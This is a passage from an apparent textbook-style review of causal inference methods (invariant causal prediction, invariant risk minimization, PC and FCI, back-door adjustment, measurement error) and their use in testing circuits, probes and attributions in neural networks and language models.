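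The pair {X₁, X₂} passes because neither setting changed the way Y produces X₂. In both settings, each variable differs from Y by independent noise with a variance of 1, so the best guess at Y is their average. But raising X₂ by one unit would not change Y, whereas someone who read the pair as a list of causes would expect Y to rise by 0.5. The algorithm therefore keeps only the variables common to all the passing subsets. Only X₁ is in both {X₁} and {X₁, X₂}, so the algorithm returns X₁, which is the right answer.

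### Assumptions and guarantee

The main assumption is that the environments do not affect Y directly, so the equation for Y and the distribution of its noise must stay the same across them. The environments may change the other variables in almost any way, and researchers do not need to know which ones changed. This resembles Woodward's condition that an intervention on X may affect Y only through X, except that many variables can change at once.

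If setting B had also raised the variance of N₁ to 4, all four subsets would fail and the algorithm would return no causes. Other violations can make it include a variable that is not a direct cause of Y. Peters and colleagues show that, under some further assumptions, any such variable is still an indirect cause of Y and not one of its effects.

The noise in Y must also be independent of Y's direct causes, which rules out hidden common causes, and the regression must have the right form. Finally, researchers may sort the data into environments by something that came before Y, but not by Y or its effects.

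Let S* be the set of direct causes, Ŝ the set that the algorithm returns, and α the chosen error rate of the test, such as 5%. Then

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α

The probability of including even one false cause is at most α. The relation between Y and S* is the same in every environment, so the test wrongly rejects S* with probability at most α. If S* passes, every variable common to all the passing subsets belongs to S*. The bound holds however many subsets are tested, because it depends only on the test of S*.

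The algorithm may still miss causes. If all the data come from one setting, the empty set passes and the algorithm returns nothing. The same happens if two settings differ only in the variance of N₂, because the distribution of Y is then the same in both. In 100 simulated scenarios, Peters and colleagues found that invariant causal prediction kept the rate of false inclusions to about 5%, while other methods' rates reached 40% or more. However, it was best at recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 scenarios. LiNGAM, a method that uses noise that does not follow a bell curve, was best in 54.

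Peters and colleagues also used data on gene activity in yeast. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, clearly varied more in strains with some other gene deleted than in ordinary yeast, so the empty set failed the test. Once they accounted for the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the remaining difference was not significant. YPL273W is therefore a plausible cause, although the algorithm would return it only if every other subset that passed also contained it.

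*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) works out exactly which subsets pass when data are unlimited and the environments meet two conditions. The environments must disturb every subset that contains an effect of Y, and they must disturb every subset that leaves out a direct cause. Settings A and B violate the first condition because neither changes the equation for X₂. Adding a third setting in which N₂ has a variance of 4 would fix this, because the best slopes there are 0.8 and 0.2, so the pair would fail.

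When both conditions hold, a subset passes if and only if it contains all the direct causes and none of the effects. The direct causes alone form the smallest passing subset, but subsets that include other variables can also pass. For example, if a variable W affects Y only through X₁, the subset {X₁, W} passes too.

With limited data, the guarantee depends on how accurate the test is. Patel measured how often several tests rejected the true causes, which should happen 5% of the time. Two natural designs rejected them 49% and 100% of the time in linear models, while the design Patel chose rejected them 6% to 9% of the time across three kinds of model. Large differences between environments make the comparison more informative but leave fewer comparable cases.

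In simulations with 1,000 candidates, four true causes and a sample size of 2,000, Patel's version of the algorithm included no false causes and found 41% of the true ones. The lasso, a standard regression method for selecting predictors, found all four but added six false ones. At a sample size of 1,000, Patel's version included some false causes because the test sometimes rejected the true set. These averages come from only eight simulated data sets.

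### Invariant risk minimization

Searching through subsets makes sense when the candidates are meaningful variables, but no single pixel makes a photograph a picture of a cow. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, imagine a classifier trained on photographs of cows, mostly in green pastures, and camels, mostly in deserts. It learns to label green landscapes as cows, so it fails to recognize cows at the beach. Suppose that 80% of the cows in photographs from one country are in pastures, and 90% in another. The link between green and "cow" then differs between the countries, while the link between the animal's shape and "cow" stays the same. Developers usually shuffle all their data together, so the difference between countries is lost.

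Invariant risk minimization (IRM) keeps the environments separate. It trains a network to compute features Φ of the input for which a single classifier w is the best possible one in every environment:

minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), where w minimizes Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) in each environment e

Here Rᵉ is the average error in environment e. This problem is very hard to solve, so Arjovsky and colleagues proposed an approximation called IRMv1. It replaces the requirement on w with a penalty that grows with how much a small change in w changes the error in each environment.

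IRM has no step that intersects the passing subsets, which matters in the example with X₁ and X₂. Their average is the best predictor in both settings, with a mean squared error of 0.5, compared with 1 for X₁ alone. IRM would therefore select the average, as would ordinary training on the pooled data. If the variance of N₂ later rose to 9, the average's error would rise to 2.5, while that of X₁ alone would stay at 1.

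Later results were mostly discouraging. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyzed data that mix stable features with features whose link to the label varies by environment. In their linear model, IRM finds the right predictor only if there are more environments than varying features, and image datasets typically have far more varying features than environments. For non-linear data, they proved that a predictor can come close to satisfying the penalized version of IRM and look right in training, yet behave like an ordinarily trained one in environments that differ enough from the training ones. Its accuracy falls almost to zero if the varying features' correlation with the label reverses in those new environments.

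Kamath, Tangella and colleagues found in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) that practical forms of IRM can miss the intended invariance even on very simple problems, and can generalize worse than ordinary training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine algorithms on seven datasets in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) and found that carefully implemented ordinary training performed as well as the best methods. According to *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), later researchers saw similar patterns on other benchmarks.

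David Lopez-Paz, who helped create IRM, acknowledges in *Against All Likelihood* (2026) that the evidence that it works better than ordinary training "was limited". He still argues that invariance is a better guide to truth than probability, because a falsehood that appears often enough in the training data becomes probable. But he considers the lack of a recipe for choosing environments a central obstacle.

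A newer method for measured variables, presented by Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, replaces the accept-or-reject test with probabilities for which features are invariant. They proved that these probabilities settle on the right features faster when the environments differ more, and designed an approximation for large numbers of features. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) also describes two other methods: Causal Dantzig, which estimates causal effects in linear models, and NegDRO, which looks for effects that keep prediction errors stable across environments.

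This line of work relies on the mechanism behind Y staying the same across environments. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) applies the same condition to text. For example, IRM suits predicting whether readers will find a review helpful, as long as the environments contain different kinds of reviews but what makes a review helpful is the same in all of them.

### What passing the test shows

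A relation that passes the invariance test has held under the changes that occurred in the data, which is weaker than holding under every intervention on its variables. The pair {X₁, X₂} would pass even in a thousand settings if they differed only in the variance of X₁. More data from the same settings would not help, but a single setting that disturbed X₂ would. The number of settings matters less than whether they include changes under which a wrong explanation would fail.

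A subset can also fail when every variable in it is a cause of Y. Suppose Y = X₁ + X₃ + noise, and the variance of X₃ differs between settings. The subset {X₁} then fails because it leaves out X₃, the other cause.

### Testing circuits on other prompts

Different sets of prompts can serve as environments when testing explanations of language models. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether circuits found on one version of a task also work on another. In one of their four tasks, entity binding, a prompt might place a key in box D and a rose in box C, then begin a sentence about the contents of box D, which the model should complete with "key". They created 32 versions of the tasks by varying features such as the grammar, the number of items or the position of the queried item.

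For each version and model, they selected the 5% of connections that seemed to matter most to the output. They then measured how well this circuit worked when activations from a different prompt replaced everything outside it. Let m be the model's preference for the correct answer over a particular wrong one. The circuit's faithfulness is

(m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

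where m(nothing) is the preference when the replacement covers the circuit too. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and a score of 0 means that it does no better than nothing.

Across three models, Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of versions of the same task. Each circuit worked on the other version about as well as that version's own circuit in only 43 pairs. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs neither did. They counted any shortfall larger than the sampling noise as a failure, so some of the failures may be small, but others were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the circuit for questions about the first item in the list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

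When an explanation of a circuit fails on new prompts, the failure shows that the explanation has a narrow range of invariance, like a spring law that holds only for small extensions. The explanation can still be correct for the original prompts, because the model's weights are the same for every prompt. For example, it may be accurate to say that a circuit retrieves the first item in a list, but not that it retrieves items from the list in general.

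Combining the prompts into one data set can hide such limits. Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic and entity binding prompts in equal numbers and looked for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixture's circuit passes on both tasks, but only 28% of its connections appear in both of the separate circuits. Another 15% appear only in the arithmetic circuit, and 55% only in the entity-binding circuit. An explanation can therefore hold across settings because it combines several mechanisms, each of which produces the behavior in some of those settings.

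The opposite mistake is to infer different mechanisms from circuits that merely look different. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The task was to copy a token from earlier in the prompt, and the prompts were grouped by how common their words were. The circuits contained different connections, but those extracted from one group generally worked on the other groups' prompts. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

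Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Direct ablations had confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the tests detected this difference. So testing a circuit on other prompts is more informative than comparing lists of connections.

### Testing probes on other prompts

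Probes can fail in the same way. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes for truthfulness in Llama-3.3-70B scored above 0.95 out of 1 on the kind of data used to train them. They generalized to several other kinds of true and false statements but did not detect sycophantic lies. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple factual statements were nearly perfect on them from the fourth layer on. But between the fourth and tenth layers, the probes' ranking reversed completely when the statements contained a negation, placing false statements above true ones. Smaller shifts also matter in practice. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* warns that a threshold for flagging harmful requests does not carry over from one data set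 to another, so users need to recalibrate it on their own data.

Passing these tests is weaker evidence for a probe than for a circuit. Each test of a circuit intervenes by replacing activations, while a probe only reads them, however many sets of prompts it passes. A refusal probe might really be detecting harmfulness, and only prompts that separate the two, such as harmful requests that the model accepts, can help determine which it detects.

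## Confounders and the assumptions that exclude them

Invariant causal prediction compares several settings. Often there is only one, and researchers then have to infer causes from the pattern of correlations. They look at which variables are correlated, and which of those correlations disappear among cases that share the same value of some other variable. If knowing X doesn't help us predict Y once we know Z, then X and Y are independent given Z. Inferring causes from such patterns requires four assumptions.

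### Four assumptions about observational data

One assumption is that the set of variables includes every common cause. Spirtes and Zhang (2016), in *Causal discovery and inference*, call a set of variables causally sufficient if it contains every direct cause that two of its members share. In the earlier example, where Z affects both X and Y, the set {X, Y, Z} is causally sufficient but {X, Y} is not. Someone who recorded only X and Y could therefore mistake their correlation for an effect of one on the other.

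Under the causal Markov condition, each variable in a causally sufficient set is independent of everything it does not affect, given its direct causes. In the example, Z is the only direct cause of Y, and Y equals 1 in 90% of cases with Z = 1, whether X is 0 or 1. The condition amounts to assuming that all correlations come from causal relations. This assumption fails when a definition links the variables. A country's GDP for the year is the sum of its monthly figures, so it correlates with January's GDP, which is part of the total and not a cause of it.

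Faithfulness is the converse assumption, that the data contain no independences except those the Markov condition implies. It fails when two effects cancel, as with the earlier direct cause that was not a total cause. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) gives such cancellation as a classic violation. If a drug raises the heart rate directly but also releases a hormone that lowers it by the same amount, the drug and the heart rate are uncorrelated, and a researcher who assumes faithfulness will wrongly conclude that neither affects the other.

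Spirtes and Zhang defend faithfulness by arguing that exact cancellation is improbable. It has probability zero if the effect strengths come from any smooth probability distribution. The argument is weak for systems designed to stay in balance. A good thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees in any weather, so the indoor temperature does not correlate with the outdoor temperature, even though the outdoor temperature affects it. Near-cancellations also matter, because a limited sample cannot distinguish a tiny correlation from none. *Algebraic Statistics in Practice* (2019) calls this a real limitation when there are many variables. In bad cases, the number of variables must grow more slowly than the logarithm of the sample size.

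The last assumption is that selection into the data does not depend on an effect of the variables under study. Suppose half of all students are good at math and half at music, independently, and a school gives scholarships to those good at either. Among the scholarship holders, everyone who is bad at music is good at math, but only half of those good at music are also good at math. The two talents are negatively correlated in this group even though neither affects the other and they share no cause. Similarly, a researcher who studies only the prompts that a model refused can wrongly conclude that two unrelated triggers of refusal are related.

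### The PC algorithm on three variables

The PC algorithm, which takes its name from Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, makes all four assumptions. Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019), in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, describe how it works. With three variables, the steps are:

1. Draw a line without arrowheads between every pair.
2. Erase the line between any two variables that are independent.
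3. Erase the line between any two variables that are independent given the third.
4. If X and Y have lost their line but both still connect to Z, check how they lost it. If they were independent without any reference to Z, point both remaining lines at Z.

There are four ways to connect X and Y through Z:

| True structure | X and Y overall | X and Y given Z | Output of PC |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Z → Y | Correlated | Independent | X – Z – Y |
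| X ← Z ← Y | Correlated | Independent | X – Z – Y |
| X ← Z → Y | Correlated | Independent | X – Z – Y |
| X → Z ← Y | Independent | Correlated | X → Z ← Y |

Only the structure in the last row, where Z is a common effect like the scholarship in the earlier example, implies a distinct set of independences. The other three imply the same independences, so no amount of data about independence can distinguish them.

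For the Z-X-Y example, PC returns X – Z – Y. This correctly rules out a direct effect of X on Y, but it leaves two possible answers for the effect of setting X. If X affects Z and Z affects Y, then changing X from 0 to 1 raises the probability of Y by the full 0.48. Under the other two structures, it changes nothing. The data narrow the effect to 0.48 or 0, and choosing between them requires knowledge from outside the data. In the refusal case, that knowledge is easy to get. Z is whether the question concerns recent events, which was settled before the model ran, so no activation can have caused it.

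A fourth variable sometimes helps. Suppose PC has found X → Z ← Y, and W correlates with all three but is independent of X and Y given Z. If W affected Z, it would be another separate cause of Z and would not correlate with X, so the arrow must run from Z to W.

PC finds the right set of structures if it has unlimited data and its independence tests make no mistakes. With limited data, Glymour and colleagues say, such methods generally provide no error probabilities or confidence intervals for the structure. This is a disadvantage compared with invariant causal prediction, which limits the chance of including a false cause. The output is also hard to check because, as Spirtes and Zhang point out, a causal model makes predictions about a population in which someone has intervened, and that population may not exist.

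### Hidden causes and non-Gaussian noise

Fast causal inference (FCI), an extension of PC, drops the assumption that researchers have recorded every common cause. According to *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), FCI can also handle selection, but it still assumes the Markov condition, faithfulness and correct test results, and it takes much more computation than PC.

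FCI's answer is vaguer than PC's. Where PC returns X → Z ← Y, FCI replaces the tail of each arrow with a circle, which means "unknown". The resulting graph implies that Z does not cause X, but X may cause Z, or a hidden variable may cause both. For the other three structures, FCI puts circles at both ends of both lines.

FCI can sometimes show that a hidden common cause exists. Suppose X and Y are correlated, A directly affects only X, and B directly affects only Y. If X caused Y, A would correlate with Y, and if Y caused X, B would correlate with X. If neither correlation appears in the data, X and Y must be linked by an unrecorded common cause. Glymour and colleagues illustrate FCI with a similar case.

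Like PC, LiNGAM assumes that there are no hidden common causes. It also assumes that the effects are linear and that the noise does not follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). These added assumptions let it find the direction of causation when there are only two variables, which PC cannot do.

Suppose C and N are independent, each equals 1 or −1 with equal probability, and C causes E through the equation E = C + N. Predicting E from C leaves an error of N, which is 1 or −1 equally often whatever C is. The best linear prediction of C from E is E/2. This prediction is right when E is 2 or −2, but off by 1 when E is 0. The error depends on E, so E cannot be a cause of C with independent noise. If C and N both followed bell curves, the errors would be independent in both directions, and the method could not distinguish cause from effect.

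LiNGAM did well in the simulations by Peters and colleagues, but *Analysis of cause-effect inference by comparing regression errors* notes that it performs poorly when the relation is nonlinear or the noise is Gaussian.

### Back-door adjustment

The earlier formula for adjusting for Z is a special case of back-door adjustment, which researchers who know the causal graph can use with a whole set of variables S:

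P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_s P(Y | X = x, S = s) P(S = s)

The formula is valid if S contains no effects of X and comparing cases with the same S blocks every "back-door" path, meaning every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X. The data must also include cases of both X = 0 and X = 1 for each value of S.

In the Z-X-Y example, the only back-door path is X ← Z → Y, so S = {Z} works as long as the records of Z are accurate. In 1,000 typical cases, the number with Y = 1 would be:

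| | X = 1 | X = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Z = 1 | 360 of 400 | 90 of 100 |
| Z = 0 | 10 of 100 | 40 of 400 |
| All cases | 370 of 500 | 130 of 500 |

The bottom row gives the misleading comparison of 0.74 with 0.26, but X makes no difference within either row above it. Z equals 1 in half of all cases, so the formula gives those two rows equal weight and returns 0.5 whether X is 0 or 1. The raw comparison weights the rows differently for the two groups, because most cases with X = 1 have Z = 1 and most cases with X = 0 have Z = 0.

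Adjusting for more variables can make an estimate worse. Adjusting for a step on the way from X to Y removes part of the effect, and adjusting for a common effect of X and Y creates a correlation, as with the scholarships. Even adjusting for a confounder can add error. In *ConfoundingSHAP*, Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues (2026) define confounding bias as the observed difference minus the causal one, and point out that it can be zero because two confounders cancel. If age inflates the apparent effect of a treatment by 0.2 and income deflates it by 0.2, the raw comparison is right, and adjusting for age alone makes the estimate 0.2 too low.

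### Sensitivity analysis

If nobody recorded the confounder, sensitivity analysis asks how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose a hidden variable U is either 0 or 1, and it raises the probability of Y by the same amount whatever X is. The bias in the raw comparison is then

bias = (effect of U on the probability of Y) × (difference in how common U is between the two groups)

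In the example, Z raises the probability of Y by 0.8 and is 60 percentage points more common when X = 1. The bias is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, which accounts for the entire observed difference.

A researcher who had not recorded Z would have to set limits on both factors. If they assumed that no omitted variable could change the probability of Y by more than 0.5, or differ between the groups by more than 40 points, the bias could be at most 0.2. They would put the effect of X between 0.28 and 0.68. The true effect is zero, so this range would be wrong, but a reader could see which assumption to question. Some methods set a limit on the bias directly. Brockschmidt and colleagues mention one whose only parameter is the maximum size of the average bias.

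### Probes for information the model does not use

Confounding also occurs inside neural networks. The input determines the activations and the output, so an activation can correlate with the output without affecting it, and a probe measures only the correlation. The back-door path runs from the activation through the input to the output.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (*Amnesic Probing*, 2020) studied BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, removed the probe's direction from the activations, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe could beat guessing. They then had BERT predict words from the edited activations. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions instead.

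| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before removal | After removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The probes found phrase boundaries easily, but removing that information did no harm. Removing part-of-speech information did a lot of harm, far more than removing random directions. The result for grammatical relations is less informative than it looks, because the procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing that many random ones did almost as much damage.

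These figures come from tests in which BERT could see the word it was predicting. When the word was hidden, removing information about where phrases start lowered BERT's accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. So the experiment shows only that the final step does not need this information when the word is visible, not that BERT never uses it.

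Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, tested small networks on closing nested brackets in the right order, a task whose relevant variables are known exactly. A probe could estimate how deeply nested each position was, with a correlation of 0.67 on the harder versions, but removing the directions that carried this information did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the attention link to the matching opening bracket reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for a random link. Other interventions showed that the removed directions do help determine which positions the network attends to. A null result from removing information in one place therefore does not prove that the network makes no use of it.

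In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for whether a statement is true in a larger model, Gemma-2-9B. They split the activations into 16,384 features and ranked these by how much the probe relies on them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's "True" or "False" answer is to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that only the probe relied on and 1% for 16 random features.

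Features chosen for their influence on the answer unsurprisingly had more influence. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap shrank to 12% versus 8.5%. But the features the probe weighted most heavily still had much less effect than their weights would suggest, and somewhat more than random features, so the probe reads a mixture of what the model uses and what it doesn't.

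A failed probe is also weak evidence that a part of a network is irrelevant. In image models trained to count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that patches containing objects influenced the answer in the middle layers, even though probes could barely read the count from them there. In the final layer, probes could read the count from those patches, but the patches no longer influenced the answer.

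Removing a concept cleanly is also difficult. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) describes a trade-off between removing the concept completely and leaving other concepts intact.

### Concepts that occur together

Some explanations score human concepts, such as "car" or "red", instead of activations. These scores can reflect correlations in the data. If most photographs of bicycles also show cars, a method may report that a classifier relies on cars to recognize bicycles, even if deleting the cars would not change its answer.

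Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, proposed measuring the effect of an intervention on the concept instead. For a concept C, a classifier f and an image I, the causal concept effect is

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

where E stands for the average over images. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using images in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. Despite this, the network learned to ignore color. Recoloring the bars did not change its answers, so the causal concept effect was zero. But TCAV, a method that fits a probe for a concept and checks whether pushing along its direction would raise the score for a class, gave color the maximum score of 1.0.

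Replacing a male doctor in a photograph with a female doctor in the same pose is harder than recoloring a bar. Back-door adjustment is impractical because nobody can list everything that influences both a concept and the rest of the photograph. Adjusting for the pixels would not help, since they are effects of the concept. Goyal and colleagues therefore trained a generative model to produce pairs of images that differ in one concept. They acknowledge that such a model can itself pick up the correlations, for example by drawing cars when asked for bicycles.

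More recent work avoids this problem by generating the data from a known causal model. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) wrote structural causal models for three tasks: screening job applicants, detecting diseases and predicting violence against nurses. Each model generates values for at least eight concepts, such as age and education, and GPT-4o then writes a text that expresses them. To change a concept, the researchers set it to a new value, let the change affect the concepts downstream, and have GPT-4o write a new text with everything else the same.

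This total effect differs from the effect of changing one concept and leaving all others alone. In the job applications, for instance, gender influences education and work experience, so changing an applicant's gender can change those too. An explanation can be right about the direct effect of the word "she" on a model but wrong about the total effect of gender.

Toker and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on five models, checking how often each method ranked two changes in the same order as their true effects. The best method, which looks for a similar text with the other value of the concept, scored 0.74. Asking a language model to rewrite the text scored 0.49, about the same as guessing, although it had done best on an earlier benchmark with counterfactuals written by people. A person who edits a text usually changes the concept and little else, while the structural causal model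 also changes what the concept affects. Since GPT-4o wrote all the texts, the scores may differ on human writing.

### The watermark study

One might expect a feature attribution to reveal when a model relies on a confounded feature. In a well-known example, a photographer's watermark appeared mostly on pictures of horses. An attribution method highlighted the watermark, and researchers took this as evidence that the method had exposed the classifier's shortcut.

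Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this inference in February 2026 with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They trained networks on three versions of the data:

- confounded, with a watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats
- balanced, with the watermark on half of each
- no watermarks

The networks trained on confounded data learned the shortcut. Their score for telling cats from dogs, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing, fell from 0.92 on confounded test images to 0.79 on balanced ones. The networks trained on balanced data scored 0.89 on both.

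Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods to every test image, with and without the watermark. The watermark's pixels got about twice the average importance in all three groups of networks. If attributions revealed what a network has learned, the watermark should have scored much higher in the networks that learned the shortcut. The watermark's presence in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in its importance, depending on the method, while whether the training data were confounded or balanced explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge detector, which uses no information about the network, produced similar maps.

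The difference between confounded and balanced training was small but consistent across all five methods, so the attributions do contain some information about the shortcut. But someone looking at a single map could not see this, because the highlighted watermark would have looked just as convincing in a network trained without watermarks.

The attributions may have been right about what influences the output. Even networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean images but 0.85 on the confounded ones, so the watermark evidently affected their answers. But this influence doesn't show that a network has learned to associate watermarks with dogs. The study covers one type of image network with the methods' default settings, and other combinations may do better. Comparing a network's accuracy on test sets with different watermark patterns clearly revealed the shortcut without any attribution.

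### What full access to a network settles

Researchers do not need most of the assumptions in this section to measure effects inside a network. Overwriting an activation closes the back-door path through the input, and comparing two runs on the same input holds every common cause fixed. Researchers also do not need to assume faithfulness to calculate the effect of a particular change, since they can make the change and run the network.

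This certainty covers only the part of the causal chain inside the network. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, add a layer of concepts to an existing network and train it so that information can reach the new output only through them. This lets them measure exactly how much each concept contributes. But they state that these measurements describe the model they built, not the effects of its inputs. The new output layer also only imitates the original network, so it may arrive at its outputs differently.

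Claims about the world are still subject to the usual problems of causal inference. As Clark and colleagues point out, a feature can predict a disease because it causes the disease, because the disease causes it, or because both have a common cause. A classifier can use the feature equally well in all three cases, so proving that it relies on a shadow in a scan does not show how the shadow and the disease are causally related.

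The benchmark by Toker and colleagues shows how much the two kinds of effect can differ, because the effects in its simulated world are known. In the data on violence against nurses, changing a nurse's gender shifted the true risk by 1.27 on their scale, and changing race shifted it by 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions shifted by 0.59 for gender and 0.72 for race. These figures accurately measure how GPT-4o responds, but anyone who read them as facts about the simulated hospitals would wrongly conclude that race matters more than gender. Gender's true effect there is more than twice as large as that of race.

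## Measurement, choice of variables and imprecise interventions

Adjusting for a confounder removes its influence only if the records of it are accurate. In the Z-X-Y example, suppose Z is whether a question concerns recent events, X is whether some activation is high, and Y is whether the model refuses. An annotator labels each question as recent or not, and a random 20% of the labels are wrong. The true effect of X on Y is zero, but the apparent effect is 0.48 without adjustment and still 0.35 after adjusting for these labels.

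### Adjusting for a noisy label

Call the label W. In 1,000 typical cases, X equals 1 in 500, of which 400 have Z = 1 and 100 have Z = 0. The annotator assigns W = 1 to 320 of the 400 and, by mistake, to 20 of the 100. So 94% of the 340 questions with X = 1 and W = 1 really do concern recent events. Among the 500 cases with X = 0, only 100 have Z = 1. W = 1 then covers 80 questions of each kind, and only half of them concern recent events. Since Y equals 1 in 90% of cases with Z = 1 and 10% of cases with Z = 0,

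P(Y = 1 | X = 1, W = 1) = 0.94 × 0.9 + 0.06 × 0.1 = 0.85

P(Y = 1 | X = 0, W = 1) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50

The gap is the same among questions with W = 0. The number of cases with Y = 1 is:

| | X = 1 | X = 0 | Difference in rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| W = 1 | 290 of 340 | 80 of 160 | 0.35 |
| W = 0 | 80 of 160 | 50 of 340 | 0.35 |
| All cases | 370 of 500 | 130 of 500 | 0.48 |

Labels that are right 80% of the time remove only about a quarter of the bias. More data would not help, because adjusting for W leaves the back-door path through Z open whatever the sample size (Pearl 2012, *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference*).

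Adjusting for the noisy label was still better than not adjusting. *A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder* (Zhang and Lee, 2024) gives conditions under which this always holds. When Z and W each have two values, the main conditions are that Z pushes Y in the same direction whether X is 0 or 1, and that the errors in W do not depend on X or Y. The adjusted estimate then lies between the unadjusted one and the truth. The result also covers many ordered variables, such as ages recorded in ranges, but it does not directly apply to unordered categories like the topic of a question.

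The requirement about errors is easy to violate when labeling data about language models. If the annotator sees the model's answer along with the question, a refusal that mentions a knowledge cutoff may influence the label. If it does, the errors depend on Y, and the guarantee no longer applies.

Researchers who know the error rates can do better than adjusting for W. Let ε be the share of cases with Z = 1 that have the wrong label, and δ the share of cases with Z = 0 that do. Pearl's correction, written here for numbers of cases, is

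n(Z = 1) = [(1 − δ) × n(W = 1) − δ × n(W = 0)] / (1 − ε − δ)

For cases with X = 1 and Y = 1, this gives (0.8 × 290 − 0.2 × 80) / 0.6 = 360, which is the true number of those cases with Z = 1. Repeating the calculation for the other combinations of X and Y recovers all the true counts, and the estimated effect falls to zero. The calculation does not identify which individual labels are wrong.

The correction depends on having the right error rates. Assuming that only 10% of the labels were wrong would still give an effect of 0.26, and the data would be consistent with that assumption. The data would rule out a rate of 25%, because it would imply that −25 cases have X = 1, Y = 1 and Z = 0. Pearl also warns that corrected estimates vary more from sample to sample.

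Researchers can estimate the error rates by carefully checking a sample of the labels. *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* (2016) notes that researchers with several separate measurements of a confounder sometimes don't need outside information about the errors. For example, if two annotators make independent errors at the same rate e, they agree with probability e² + (1 − e)². Agreement on 68% of questions then implies an error rate of 20%, assuming the annotators are right more often than not.

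An inaccurate record is all researchers need when the treatment was chosen based on that record. For example, doctors may prescribe the HIV drug zidovudine based on a patient's measured count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell. *Sensitivity analysis for bias due to a misclassfied confounding variable* (2019) points out that adjusting for the measured count is then enough, even if it is wrong, because the doctors acted on it and not on the true count. Similarly, suppose a filter adds a safety warning to a prompt whenever a classifier gives it a high score for harmfulness. To estimate how the warning affects refusals, researchers need to adjust for the score, but the score doesn't have to be right about harm.

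### Errors in measuring behavior

Errors in measuring the outcome have different consequences. If a grader misjudges 20% of answers at random, the measured refusal rate is 0.2 plus 0.6 times the true rate. The measured effect is therefore 0.6 times the true effect, so an effect of zero stays at zero and an effect of 0.5 shrinks to 0.3.

Measurement errors that depend on the intervention are more dangerous because they can make an effect appear where there is none. When Kazei's push made answers open like refusals, many of them did not end as refusals, so a metric that checked only the opening words would have greatly exaggerated the effect. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) states that activation patching assumes, among other things, that the behavioral metric reflects the property the claim is about.

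In *Causal complexity and psychological measurement* (2024), the philosopher Markus Eronen argues that a reading is a valid measure of something only if that thing causes the reading, as temperature causes a thermometer's reading. A correlation that arises from a common cause is not enough, because the reading stops tracking its target when something other than the common cause changes the target. A probe meant to measure refusal would fail this test if it actually detected harmfulness.

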